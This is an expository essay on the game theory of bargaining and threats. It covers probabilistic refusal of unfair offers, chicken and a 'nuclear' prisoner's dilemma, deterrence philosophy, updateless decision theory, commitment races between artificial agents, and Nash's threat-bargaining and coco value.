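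The model convincingly explains why responders refuse low offers, but not really why the split should be equal. Nowak and colleagues assume that nobody demands more as a responder than they would keep as a proposer. They note that without this restriction, responders could take almost everything if proposers knew their minimums perfectly, because proposers would have to meet whatever minimum the responder had.

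### Refusing only some of the time

A responder who rejects everything below $5 gets nothing from a proposer who honestly believes that $4.99 is fair. Yudkowsky (2013) suggested in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* that a player can limit this loss by accepting a bargain it considers unfair, provided that the other side also ends up with less than it would have got from a fair one.

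*Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes a novel in which Yudkowsky later turned this into a rule about probabilities. Children in the story learn to divide a prize by rolling dice. The responder accepts any offer that is at least fair, and accepts an unfair one with a probability just low enough that the proposer expects slightly less than a fair share. The adults stress that the rule is not retaliation, because a low offer may be an honest mistake.

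A proposer who offers q dollars out of $10 keeps 10 − q if the responder accepts, so if the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer expects p × (10 − q). This is less than the fair share of $5 as long as p is below 5/(10 − q), which is 5/6 for an offer of $4 and 5/9 for an offer of $1. To leave a small margin, Yudkowsky suggests raising the fraction to the power 1.01. The table compares the resulting probabilities with how often people accepted each offer in one study he cites.

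| Offer | Acceptance under the rule | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Acceptance by people | Proposer expects from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | 20% | $1.80 |

When a proposer offers $4, a responder who always rejects it gets nothing, while one who follows the rule gets $3.33 on average. Other random rules also make $5 the best offer but waste more money. For example, if a responder accepted each offer with a probability equal to the share offered, the proposer would still do best by offering half, but the responder would reject half of all fair offers.

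People reject very low offers much more often than the rule would. Those who scored well on a test of careful reasoning rejected less often, and accepted $4 about 92 per cent of the time. A proposer facing them expects to keep $5.52 by offering $4 and $4.95 by offering $5, so these responders would have received more $5 offers if they had rejected $4 a little more often.

Responders who follow the rule barely punish the proposer, which makes the rule efficient but also fragile. A proposer who offers $4 loses only about a cent on average. If more than about one responder in 110 accepts anything, and the proposer can't tell who they are, the proposer profits from offering everyone $4. The remaining responders can compensate by refusing more often. If a fifth of responders accept anything, the others should accept offers of $4 less than 79 per cent of the time and offers of $1 less than 44 per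 cent of the time. If more than five ninths accept anything, offering $1 is profitable even if the others always reject it.

### Yielding to a threat 97 times in 100

The same calculation applies to threats. In a game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 0 | −1 |
| You go straight | 5 | −100 |

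Suppose the drivers consider it fair to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each an expected payoff of (5 − 1)/2 = 2. If one driver instead commits to going straight and the other swerves with probability y, the committed driver's expected payoff is 5y − 100(1 − y). This is less than 2 when y is below 102/105, or about 0.971, so the threatened driver can give in about 97 per cent of the time and still make the threat less attractive than the coin toss.

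At this probability, a threatened driver's expected payoff is about −3.8, compared with −1 from always swerving and −100 from never swerving. The extra loss is worthwhile only if it deters enough threats. Suppose opponents always threaten a driver who is known to swerve, and any opponent who makes no threat agrees to the coin toss. A driver who follows the rule does better than one who always swerves if fewer than about 51 per cent of opponents still threaten him. A driver who never swerves does better than one who always swerves only if fewer than about 3 per cent do.

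The target loses this little under the rule only because a crash would be so bad for the threatener. In the small threat game from the beginning, the threatener loses only 2 by carrying out the threat, so the target must keep its chance of paying below a third. Its expected payoff after a threat is then about −8, compared with −10 if it always refuses, so randomising helps only a little. Against the ransomware gang in the earlier example, which needs fewer than 3 per cent of victims to pay, the rule is almost the same as never paying.

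Yudkowsky justifies the rule by what he calls logical decision theory. Even after receiving an offer, an agent following this theory chooses the policy that works best given that others may have predicted it. The agent therefore responds to a committed opponent as it would to any other. The rule applies to a robot that someone designed to demand $9, but not to a field that yields a poor harvest, because refusing the harvest would not increase the yield. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has formally derived the rule from the theory. His justification also leaves open whether a threatener could commit first to ignoring the target's policy.

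### When the target does not know the other side's payoffs

To calculate how often to give in, the target needs to know what the threatener would gain and lose, which gives the threatener a reason to mislead the target. In the game of chicken, suppose the committed driver would lose only 10 in a crash but has convinced the other driver that he would lose 100. The other driver then swerves 97 per cent of the time, and the committed driver's expected payoff is about 4.6, far more than the 2 from a coin toss. Threateners gain against this rule by exaggerating how badly a crash would hurt them, whereas they usually want to look as if they have little to lose.

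A target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs can refuse. One who has some information can give in with a probability low enough to make the threat unprofitable under every plausible estimate of those payoffs. This works but can lower the target's own payoff. If the threatener's loss from a crash might be anywhere from 10 to 100, the target must swerve less than 80 per cent of the time, and its expected payoff once threatened falls from −3.8 to −20.8.

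### When the players disagree about what is fair

To use the rule, the responder must also decide what share is fair, and the arithmetic works for any share. A responder who thinks $9 is fair could use it to make $9 the proposer's best offer. Formal definitions of a fair split exist, but players may disagree about which to use.

Proposers can protect themselves from such demands by following the rule too. Yudkowsky recommends that a proposer facing a responder who accepts only $9 offer that amount with a probability of at most 55 per cent. The responder then expects at most $4.95, slightly less than the $5 it could have had by being reasonable.

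Honest disagreements about what is fair still waste money. Suppose the proposer thinks it fair to keep $6 of the $10, perhaps because he did more of the work, while the responder thinks they should split it equally. He offers $4, and she accepts just under five times in six. On average he gets about $5 and she gets about $3.33, so together they lose about $1.67. If he thinks he deserves $7, they lose about $2.86. In either case he gains nothing over offering half, so he has a reason to reconsider, but if he doesn't, she still gets less than half.

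Yudkowsky's 2013 post uses a four-round prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 12 points and mutual defection gives each 8. One player thinks 12 each is fair, while the other thinks it should get 13 and its partner 11. They might settle on 10 for the first player and 11 for the second. Each then gets less than the other considers fair, so neither has profited from its own claim. But together they gain only 5 points over mutual defection, when full cooperation would have gained them 8.

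A commenter on the post proposed giving each player what the other thinks is fair for it, which would be 11 and 12 here. This wastes only 1 point, but it makes each player's payoff independent of its own claim. A player could then lower the other's share without losing anything itself, out of spite or as a threat. In Yudkowsky's version, a player who claims too much loses something. *Cooperative Oracles* later developed the idea formally for games in which each player has its own set of outcomes that it does not consider exploitative.

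Some waste may be unavoidable. Yudkowsky proposed his solution in response to a proof by Stuart Armstrong that no bargaining method can both avoid waste entirely and give players no incentive to misrepresent their preferences. How much the players lose depends on how far apart their ideas of fairness are. These ideas are often close when the players are dividing a simple sum of money. When the deal covers many issues and each side values them differently, they could be so far apart that the rule does little better than outright refusal.

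### When the proposer can try again

The rule assumes that a rejected offer ends the negotiation. Suppose the proposer can make a second offer. He first proposes to keep $9, and the responder accepts half the time. If she refuses, he offers an equal split, which she accepts. On average he gets (9 + 5)/2 = $7 and she gets $3.

Accepting the first offer less often does not solve the problem. As long as the proposer can fall back on $5, any chance that the responder accepts $1 raises his expected payoff above $5. She therefore has to reject every unfair offer that he might still improve, and randomise only over his final one. She could instead announce that she will treat his first offer as final, but she then has to reject even a fair second offer.

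Such firmness can prevent good deals. A buyer may return with a better offer because another purchase fell through, or because he learned that the car is worth more than he thought. Both sides would gain from reopening the negotiation, but the seller can't always tell new information from a bargaining tactic. Nobody seems to have found a version of the rule that allows second offers based on new information without also rewarding buyers who pretend to have it.

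### When the other side does not trust the dice

A responder offered $4 would rather accept it than roll the dice. If she rolls them in private, she can claim that the roll came up "accept". A proposer who suspects this expects to keep $6 if he offers $4, so the rule no longer deters him.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use the method at work. Before a performance review, the writer told his boss that the probability of his staying would be 100 per cent if he got the highest rating, 90 per cent after an average rating, 70 per cent after a below-average one and 50 per cent if the company put him on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. We can't tell from the story whether the announcement affected his rating.

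His boss did not watch him roll the die, but he had offered a way to check the result. He would choose a secret number to determine the outcome and give his boss a "hash" of it, a kind of digital fingerprint, in advance. When he revealed the number, his boss could use the hash to confirm that he had not changed it. His boss thought this was unnecessary. The writer ran a risk analysis team at a financial company. One commenter warned that colleagues elsewhere might see the same announcement as a nasty trick and stop trusting him.

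If a responder receives many offers, a public record of their decisions can replace a visible roll of the dice. A responder who should accept $4 about 83 per cent of the time has less than half a per cent chance of accepting 30 such offers in a row, so others would soon detect a cheat who never refused. Checking is much harder in the game of chicken, because a driver who follows the rule still has about a 5 per cent chance of swerving in all of his first hundred encounters, and few drivers would survive the crashes needed to prove that they follow it.

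## A prisoner's dilemma with a mutually destructive option

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong added a bomb to the prisoner's dilemma, using an example he credited to Yudkowsky. A countess and a baron can each cooperate, defect or set off a bomb that ruins them both. Going straight in the game of chicken benefits a driver if the other swerves, but setting off the bomb does a player no good whatever the other does. Armstrong made the loss infinite. Yudkowsky's later version, the "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma", gives both players −100, which is easier to work with because a threat of infinite loss is not worth making if it has any chance of failing.

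| Payoffs (baron, countess) | Countess cooperates | Countess defects | Countess uses the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −100, −100 |
| Baron defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −100, −100 |
| Baron uses the bomb | −100, −100 | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

If the two players choose at the same moment and know nothing about each other's plans, both defect and get 1, just as they would without the bomb.

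### What the baron gains by predicting the countess

In Armstrong's story, the baron can predict the countess. He considers different policies for answering her moves and works out what she would do in response to each. She takes his policy as a fact about the world and does the best she can. Without the bomb, he has four policies:

- If he always cooperates, she defects. He gets 0 and she gets 5.
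- If he does the opposite of whatever she does, she also defects, with the same result.
- If he always defects, she defects too, and each gets 1.
- If he copies her move, she gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she cooperates and each gets 3.

He therefore copies her, and both gain from his ability to predict. He could do even better by randomising. If he answers defection with defection, and cooperation with cooperation slightly more than a third of the time, she gets slightly more than 1 by cooperating and he averages almost 4.33, which is also the most an extortioner can get in the repeated game.

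With the bomb, he can get 5, the highest payoff in the game. His policy is now to defect if she cooperates and to set off the bomb if she does anything else. She gets 0 by cooperating and −100 otherwise, so she cooperates. Without the bomb, he had to leave her at least 1, because she could get that much by defecting. The bomb lowers her minmax payoff from 1 to −100.

The baron wins because the countess treats his policy as fixed, while he treats her choice as something his policy can influence. Having a bomb doesn't explain his win, since she has one too. If they swapped roles, she would get 5 and he would get 0. If both adopted the blackmailer's policy, the only moves consistent with both policies would be for both to set off their bombs. If he could see that she would defect no matter what, threatening her would get him −100, so he would defect too and each would get 1.

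The threat gains him 2 if it works and loses him 103 if it fails, compared with the 3 he could get by copying her. By the break-even formula, he also needs to be more than 98 per cent sure that she will give in.

### Doing at least as well as a rock

Yudkowsky advises someone in the countess's position to compare herself with a rock, meaning anything that makes the same move whatever the other player does. A rock that always defects gets 1 from the baron, while the countess gets 0. In a passage quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, a 2025 LessWrong post, he argues that a rational agent should never do worse than a rock, because behaving like one is simple and takes little effort. Nobody would threaten a rock, because the threat could not change what it does. An agent should therefore not make itself able to give in to threats.

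It should still be able to respond to good offers, since a rock that always defects can never reach mutual cooperation. If the baron can see the countess's policy before choosing his own, these are the results:

| Countess's policy | Baron's best reply | Baron | Countess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do whatever is best given his policy | Threaten her, then defect | 5 | 0 |
| Always defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
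| Cooperate if he will cooperate in return, otherwise defect | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |

The third policy is possible if the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, which is one of the cases Yudkowsky has in mind. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) describes the simplest such program, which the economist Preston McAfee proposed. It cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3, and neither can gain by submitting a different one.

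But a player can also use a program to make a threat. Suppose the baron submits one that defects if the countess's program always cooperates, and sets off the bomb if she submits anything else. Her best reply is to submit the program that always cooperates, and this is an equilibrium too. When players can read each other's code, both fair deals and blackmail are possible, so they still need some way to determine which one they get.

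Yudkowsky allows one exception to his principle. An agent may do worse than a rock against someone who wants to punish a particular way of making decisions and will accept a loss to do so. The 2025 post replies with such a case, a threatener who bombs rocks so that nobody gains by becoming one. This threatener is also a rock, since he bombs everyone who refuses, so his victims must surrender or be bombed. The post says that he has turned the game into hawk-dove, the biologists' name for chicken, and questions whether a rational agent would refuse him.

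### How many rocks can a threatener afford to bomb?

The reply depends on other targets watching. If the baron will never meet anyone else, bombing a rock gets him −100 instead of 1, with no later benefit. If others are watching, he can build a reputation, like the chain store that fights entrants, but his loss is much larger relative to the gain. Each bombing lowers his payoff by 101 compared with mutual defection, and each target who gives in instead of refusing raises it by 4, so a bombing has to persuade more than 25 others to give in before he comes out ahead.

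A smaller bomb would serve him better. The countess gives in as long as the explosion would leave her below 0, so a bomb that puts both players at −1 is enough. Bombing a refuser then lowers his payoff by only 2, and he gains overall if this persuades one other target to give in.

A target who refuses has a similar problem, because some threateners may carry out their threats regardless. Suppose the other threateners check a target's policy first, then defect against refusers and blackmail everyone else. A refuser then gets 1 from each threatener who checks and suffers the explosion with each one who doesn't, while a target who gives in always gets 0.

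| Payoff to each player after an explosion | Threatening everyone beats mutual defection if fewer than this share of targets refuse | Refusing beats giving in if fewer than this share of threateners never back down |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| −10 | 26.7% | 9.1% |
| −1 | 66.7% | 50% |

Both sides can tolerate meeting many stubborn opponents when the bomb is smallest, but neither can when it is largest. So the threat of bombing rocks is most plausible when the damage is small. It sounds most frightening in the version with −100, but it is also hardest to make profitable there.

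Flexibility always helps when the other side's behaviour is already settled. A threatener who spares known refusers gets 1 from each of them instead of −100. A target who gives in only to threateners who will never back down avoids ruin and loses nothing elsewhere. But such a target rewards threateners for becoming unable to back down, just as a threatener who spares refusers rewards targets for becoming unable to give in. Each player therefore wants to be stubborn only when the other is flexible.

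### Is it rational to carry out a threat that has failed?

A threatener who meets a refuser has to set off the bomb even though doing so can no longer change the refuser's mind. Philosophers writing about nuclear deterrence debated whether this could be rational. Gregory Kavka argued in 1978 that a government could be right to intend to retaliate, because the intention prevents an attack, even though retaliating would be wrong. A rational and decent leader might then be unable to form the intention.

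Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983 shows the same difficulty in a case that doesn't involve war. A billionaire will pay someone $1 million if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make them ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, and they keep it even if they never drink. At midnight they already know they will have no reason to drink by the afternoon, so it is hard to see how they could intend to.

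David Gauthier thought that rational agents could form such intentions and act on them. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality, and the Practical Duties of Agents*, MacIntosh (2013) traces how Gauthier's view changed. Under Gauthier's 1984 theory, it is rational to form an intention if forming it has the best expected results, and rational to carry out any intention that it was rational to form.

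Suppose an enemy will certainly attack a country that makes no threat, and the attack will lower the country's payoff by 10. A sincere threat to retaliate reduces the chance of attack to one in ten, but retaliating would lower the country's payoff by another 10. The threat raises its expected payoff from −10 to −2, so on Gauthier's first theory the country should make the threat and carry it out if the enemy attacks.

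By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind and held that it is rational to carry out an intention only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if it had never formed the intention. This still allows a player in the prisoner's dilemma to promise to cooperate if the other cooperates first. Keeping the promise brings 3, which is less than the 5 from breaking it but more than the 1 the player would have got if there had been no promise and both had defected. Retaliation fails the test because it leaves the country at −20, when it would have been at −10 if it had never made a threat. A rational country therefore cannot sincerely threaten to retaliate, and it suffers the attack.

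MacIntosh points out that Gauthier's second theory also rules out some useful promises. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the other player will cooperate first, but only if the agent is certain to cooperate afterwards. With the standard payoffs, promising to cooperate has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, compared with 1 from mutual defection. But the theory rules the promise out because there is a one-in-five chance that the agent will have to cooperate with a defector and get 0.

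Both theories also face what MacIntosh calls the reversion problem. Once an intention has influenced the other player, an agent whose desires have not changed does best to drop it. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent who promised to cooperate should then intend to defect. Others can foresee this, so they have no reason to believe the promise.

MacIntosh's own solution is for agents to change what they want. A country that can prevent an attack only by threatening to retaliate should come to want retaliation against anyone who attacks despite the threat. If an attack comes, retaliating then best satisfies its new desires, and it no longer has the old ones that would have made it back down. MacIntosh argues that if it is rational to do what advances one's aims, it can be rational to replace those aims when doing so advances them.

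Once the threatener wants to retaliate, the threat becomes what Schelling calls a warning, and the threatener is like the tough chain store that gains from fighting. This change of desires solves the reversion problem, but it doesn't show that someone who still has the original desires has any reason to retaliate. In the 1980s, David Lewis similarly allowed that it could be rational to become someone who would retaliate, but denied that this makes the retaliation rational. He also thought the puzzle mattered less in practice than philosophers supposed, because an enemy facing a large nuclear arsenal can't be sure that its owners won't use it, whatever they intend.

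### Choosing a policy before knowing the situation

Updateless decision theory gives a more general defence of carrying out failed threats. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best effects, given what it now knows. An updateless agent instead follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it would be in.

The standard example is a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, a stranger asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. After the coin lands heads, paying gains the agent nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), so an updateless agent pays. Functional decision theory usually leads to the same choice. Under this theory, an agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure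 that others may have predicted or copied, and considers everything that depends on that procedure.

William MacAskill objected to functional decision theory in 2019 with a case in which an agent must take one of two boxes. The left box is free but contains a visible bomb, and the right box is empty and costs $100. A predictor that errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions put the bomb in the left box because it expected the agent to take the right one. If it had expected the agent to take the left box, it would have put nothing in it. Under the theory, the agent should take the left box, because that policy would almost always have saved $100. MacAskill considers it absurd to burn to death for a policy that has already failed. Defenders reply that one should judge a policy by all the cases it covers, which is also how Gauthier first defended retaliation.

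Under these theories, an updateless countess refuses even after the threat has arrived, which seems to give her the advantage, but an updateless baron may set off the bomb even after she has refused. Each judges a policy by how it would have influenced the other. An updateless agent can still learn about its opponent, but it decides in advance whether its actions will depend on what it learns, and both the threatener and the target can decide that theirs won't.

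### Acting as if one moves first

Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, identifies the mistake that two such players can make. A driver in a game of chicken, convinced that both drivers are rational, might reason, "If I go straight, he will expect me to." This is true in the sense that if the driver learns that going straight is the rational choice, he can infer that the other driver has worked this out too. But it doesn't follow that going straight would cause the other driver to expect it and swerve, because the other driver's expectation is already fixed.

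Gibbard compares this to wishful thinking about a sum. He imagines having won prizes of $58 and $67, which he can collect only if he marks the correct total on a multiple-choice test. He is slow but reliable at arithmetic, so if he is going to conclude that the total is $130, then $130 is presumably correct. It would still be foolish to mark $130 just because he would rather have $130 than $125.

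A player who makes this mistake in chicken assumes that the other driver will make the best reply to whichever move the player chooses. With the payoffs from the last section, going straight then appears to give 5, because the other driver swerves, and swerving appears to give −1, because he goes straight. If both drivers reason this way, both go straight and get −100. The correct test compares a player's moves against the same move by the other player. Going straight is best against a driver who swerves, and swerving is best against one who goes straight, so the test does not settle who should swerve.

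The baron in Armstrong's story can reason as if he moves first because the countess responds to his policy. Whether anyone else can do so depends on what their opponent sees and how the opponent reacts. Two players can't both be in the baron's position, even if each has complete information about the other. Gibbard illustrates this with two robots playing ampeh, a Ghanaian jumping game. One tries to land on the same foot as its opponent, and the other tries to land on a different foot. Each can read the other's program. If each could predict the other's choice in time, both would succeed, which is impossible. At least one of them must therefore fail to work out what the other will do.

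DiGiovanni makes a related argument about updateless agents. If both refuse to let their demands depend on what the other demands, they are again playing chicken with simultaneous moves. In the last section's version of chicken, going straight is the better choice if the chance that the other driver will swerve is above 99/104, or about 95 per cent. Two drivers who each put that chance at 96 per cent will both go straight and crash, because each calculated correctly from a wrong belief about the other.

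### Races to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how this uncertainty can push players to commit too early. He considers agents who care only about the consequences of their actions and ignore whether their options are the result of someone's threats. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone likely to give in and give in to anyone who has already made a credible threat. If two of them play chicken, each will want to throw out its steering wheel first.

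The race to commit depends on how much each player has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. A player who made a commitment yesterday has no advantage over an opponent who hasn't heard of it, and a prediction can influence someone before the predicted player has acted. The players would do better as a group if they learned more before committing, but each can gain by committing sooner, so they may bind themselves while they still understand little about the situation.

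Fair-minded players can also end up fighting. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two artificial agents that both decide to punish bullying severely but define it differently. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

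The two standards can differ even in a simple case. Suppose the players can choose one of three deals, or a lottery among them: nothing for the first player and 10 for the second, 8 for the first and 6 for the second, or 10 for the first and nothing for the second. The Nash solution is the middle deal, because its payoffs have the highest possible product, 8 × 6 = 48. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is a lottery that gives each player about 6.67. If the first player demands 8 and the second has committed to fighting anyone who demands more than 6.67, they fight over a difference of 1.33 for the first player and 0.67 for the second.

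Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with artificial agents, which may be able to rewrite their own code and so bind themselves more firmly than people can. He describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and asks readers to imagine what would have happened if she could have made the threat fully credible. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem. DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but doubts that the usual arguments for this are good enough.

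### What could give one side the advantage

If threateners and targets can both commit to ignoring each other, something else has to determine who gives way. It may be whether a player is making a threat or being stubborn in some other way. One test, suggested by Yudkowsky's rock, is whether the player would make the same move against an opponent whose move was fixed. Using the bomb fails this test, because it isn't worthwhile against any fixed move. Defecting passes, because against a fixed move it is never worse than cooperating and usually better. By this test, the blackmailer in Armstrong's game is the aggressor, and the target has a reason to refuse that the blackmailer cannot use in return.

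However, such a test doesn't change anyone's payoffs. A threatener who has already committed, or who doubts that targets will apply the test, may threaten them anyway. The test also doesn't resolve chicken, where going straight is the best move against an opponent who always swerves. If both drivers insist on doing at least as well as a rock that always goes straight, they both go straight and crash.

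Better prediction doesn't always help. The baron profits from predicting the countess only because she responds to his policy. If she defects whatever he does, he learns only that he can't get more than 1. A simple player can have an advantage over a clever one, because the clever one sees that the simple one won't change and adapts, but two simple players can ruin each other.

Fairness may work better, because both sides can think of an equal split without communicating. DiGiovanni accepts that fair demands are usually safer than aggressive ones, since more opponents will accept them. An agent that expects most others to back down may still prefer to demand more. Knowing that others have committed to fair demands may not change this, because the agent can hope they will notice its commitment and adjust, just as they hope it will adjust to theirs.

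Agents who reason alike would have a stronger reason to be fair. If two drivers were certain to make the same choice, they would either both swerve and get 0 or both crash and get −100, so they would swerve. DiGiovanni objects that sharing a decision theory doesn't make agents this similar. They may still describe the situation differently, rely on different evidence about each other and take different shortcuts in their reasoning.

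Greater intelligence won't necessarily remove these differences, because how well a bargaining method works depends on who else is bargaining. In the table of stubborn opponents, refusing is the better policy in one population and giving in is better in another. Competent agents who gained their experience in different populations could therefore learn different lessons.

Natural selection and similar processes do not clearly favour updateless agents. DiGiovanni argues that an agent following causal decision theory can also commit to refusing threats when others will see the commitment and respond to it. Agents benefit from commitments that influence others, so an agent gains nothing by accepting the harm that follows from refusing when nobody could have observed or predicted its policy.

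The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) proposed that each side commit before simulating the other, so that neither is swayed by what the other would do. But if both sides do this, they may make incompatible commitments. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and fell back on the narrower claim that the method might keep a slight overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

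Under Yudkowsky's procedure for players with different ideas of fairness, each ends up with less than the other considers fair. This would at least limit the damage from overlapping demands. DiGiovanni points out that a player might refuse to take part. If it expects the other side to back down anyway, it may worry that making disagreement less dangerous will encourage the other side to demand more. The other side could promise not to raise its demands, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure.

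An outside authority could slow the race by making every commitment provisional at first. Suppose two drivers must announce their commitments an hour before these become binding, and either can withdraw until then. They would at least learn that they were about to crash. But each would still prefer the other to withdraw, and a driver who could secretly give up the right to withdraw would restart the race. The delay therefore helps only if the authority can prevent private commitments as well as enforce public ones.

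None of these methods reliably settles who should yield, so some researchers have looked for ways to make a failed threat less destructive. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between artificial agents, published a research agenda on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how a conflict plays out that leave neither side worse off, whoever would have won.

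## Bargaining in which an unused threat changes the split

A threat can hurt its target without being carried out, because it changes what the target will settle for. Suppose Anna and Ben can share 10 if they reach an agreement and get nothing if they don't. Neither has an advantage, so they take 5 each. Anna then acquires a weapon that would lower her payoff by 1 and Ben's by 6 if she used it. In the standard theory of bargaining with threats, Anna now gets 7.5 and Ben gets 2.5, and she never uses the weapon.

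### How threats set the disagreement point

The theory comes from John Nash. His bargaining solution of 1950 takes the disagreement point as given. This is the pair of payoffs that the bargainers receive if they reach no agreement. In 1953 he let the players choose it:

1. Each player commits to a threat, which is what it will do if the talks fail.
2. Each learns the other's threat and then demands a payoff.
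3. If the demands are compatible, both players get what they asked for. If not, both carry out their threats.

Nash argued that rational players will then agree on his 1950 solution. When they are dividing money, this solution splits the total gain over the disagreement point equally. Anna's weapon moves the disagreement point from 0 for each player to −1 for her and −6 for Ben, a total of −7. An agreement is therefore worth 17 more than a breakdown, and each of them gains 8.5. Anna ends up with −1 + 8.5 = 7.5 and Ben with −6 + 8.5 = 2.5.

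In general, a threat raises the threatener's share by half the difference between the harm to the target and the cost to the threatener, here (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5. The relative size of these losses matters because Anna also wants to avoid a breakdown, and Ben can use that against her. It would make no difference to a target who could only accept or reject a fixed demand. If the weapon would cost Anna 6 and Ben 1, committing to use it would reduce her share to 2.5. Their losses can be compared here because they are dividing money, which sets a rate of exchange between their payoffs.

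All this assumes that Anna has committed to using the weapon if bargaining breaks down. If she could not commit, her threat would be empty and they would take 5 each. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) follows Harsanyi and Selten in calling bargaining with binding threats like hers "bargaining with variable threats". With fixed threats, the situation itself determines what happens after a breakdown.

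If the weapon did 11 of damage to Ben at the same cost to Anna, she would get the whole 10, and if it did more, he would have to pay her from his own money. With the original weapon, Ben still gets 2.5, which is more than he would have if he had never met her. Whether she is extorting him therefore depends on whether his 2.5 is compared with no deal or with the equal split they would have reached without the weapon.

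Ben can arm himself too. If he gets an identical weapon and the damage adds up, a breakdown costs each of them 7 and they are back to an equal split:

| Shares (Anna, Ben) | Ben unarmed | Ben armed |
|---|---|---|
| Anna unarmed | 5, 5 | 2.5, 7.5 |
| Anna armed | 7.5, 2.5 | 5, 5 |

A weapon adds 2.5 to its owner's share whatever the other player does. If weapons cost 1 each, both players buy one and end up with 4 each instead of 5, which makes the arms race a prisoner's dilemma. Breakdowns also do more harm when both players are armed. If one negotiation in ten fails for an unrelated reason, two unarmed players can expect 4.5 each, while two armed players would expect 3.8 each even if their weapons were free.

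### The coco value

Nash's method requires solving a game of threats first and a bargaining problem afterwards. Kalai and Kalai give a single formula for two players who can pay each other. They call the result the cooperative-competitive value, or "coco" value for short. Suppose the 10 comes from a joint project that pays each player 5:

| Payoffs (Anna, Ben) | Ben joins | Ben stays out |
|---|---|---|
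| Anna joins | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Anna stays out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Anna uses the weapon | −1, −6 | −1, −6 |

Let A be Anna's payoff in an outcome and B be Ben's. One can write A as (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2, and B as (A + B)/2 − (A − B)/2. The first term is the same for both players, so their interests in it coincide. In the second term, whatever one gains the other loses. The coco value adds the solutions of these two simpler games:

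Anna's value = the highest possible (A + B)/2 + the minmax value of (A − B)/2.

The highest average payoff is 5, when both join. In the contest over (A − B)/2, Anna tries to make the number as large as possible and Ben tries to make it as small as possible. She can guarantee 2.5 by using the weapon. Her value is therefore 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 and his is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, the same as in Nash's model. Both join the project, which pays them 5 each, and Ben gives Anna 2.5.

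The agreement with Nash is expected because, as Kalai and Kalai point out, the solutions of Nash, Howard Raiffa, Selten, and Kalai and Rosenthal all coincide for two players who know each other's payoffs and can make side payments. The coco value also gives sensible results in games without threats. In one of their examples, a player can give up $1 to bring another player $3. Under the coco value, the first player does this and receives $2 in return, so each ends up $1 better off.

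It is surprisingly hard to object to this result without giving up something that looks harmless. Consider these steps:

1. Suppose Anna can do nothing except use the weapon, and Ben has a button that gives her 7.5 and him 2.5. Whether or not he presses it, she finishes exactly 5 ahead. A reasonable solution should therefore also put her 5 ahead, and if it wastes nothing, it gives her 7.5 and him 2.5.
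2. Now let Anna join the project or stay out as well. If extra options never hurt the player who has them, she still gets at least 7.5.
3. Take away Ben's button. If losing an option never helps, he still gets no more than 2.5. The project can still produce 10, so she still gets at least 7.5.

A similar argument starting from Ben's side shows that Anna gets no more than 7.5. A theory that gives Anna 5 therefore has to reject one of the assumptions, most obviously the one that extra options never hurt the player who has them. Schelling had already shown that that assumption is false for players who can commit, since a bargainer may gain by losing the ability to concede.

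Kalai and Kalai offer the coco value mainly to arbitrators, as an efficient and fair outcome, and don't claim that people actually bargain this way. They note that games with binding contracts have many equilibria. In some of these, Ben rationally binds himself to accept nothing below 5.

### Leaving coercion out of the baseline

David Gauthier wanted to derive morality from bargains between rational agents, but the result would be hard to accept as morality if the best-armed bargainer got the most. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he excluded coercion from the disagreement point. A player may not count anything it gets by making the other player worse off than if the first were absent. Without Anna, Ben would have 0. Her weapon would put him at −6, so the threat doesn't count, the disagreement point stays at 0 for each, and they take 5 each.

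Gauthier defends this with a story about masters who offer to put away their whips if their slaves go on serving them willingly. Both sides would gain, because using force burdens the masters and hurts the slaves. But once the whips are gone, the slaves have no reason to keep to such terms, because in Gauthier's view rational people voluntarily honour only bargains that began from a position free of coercion.

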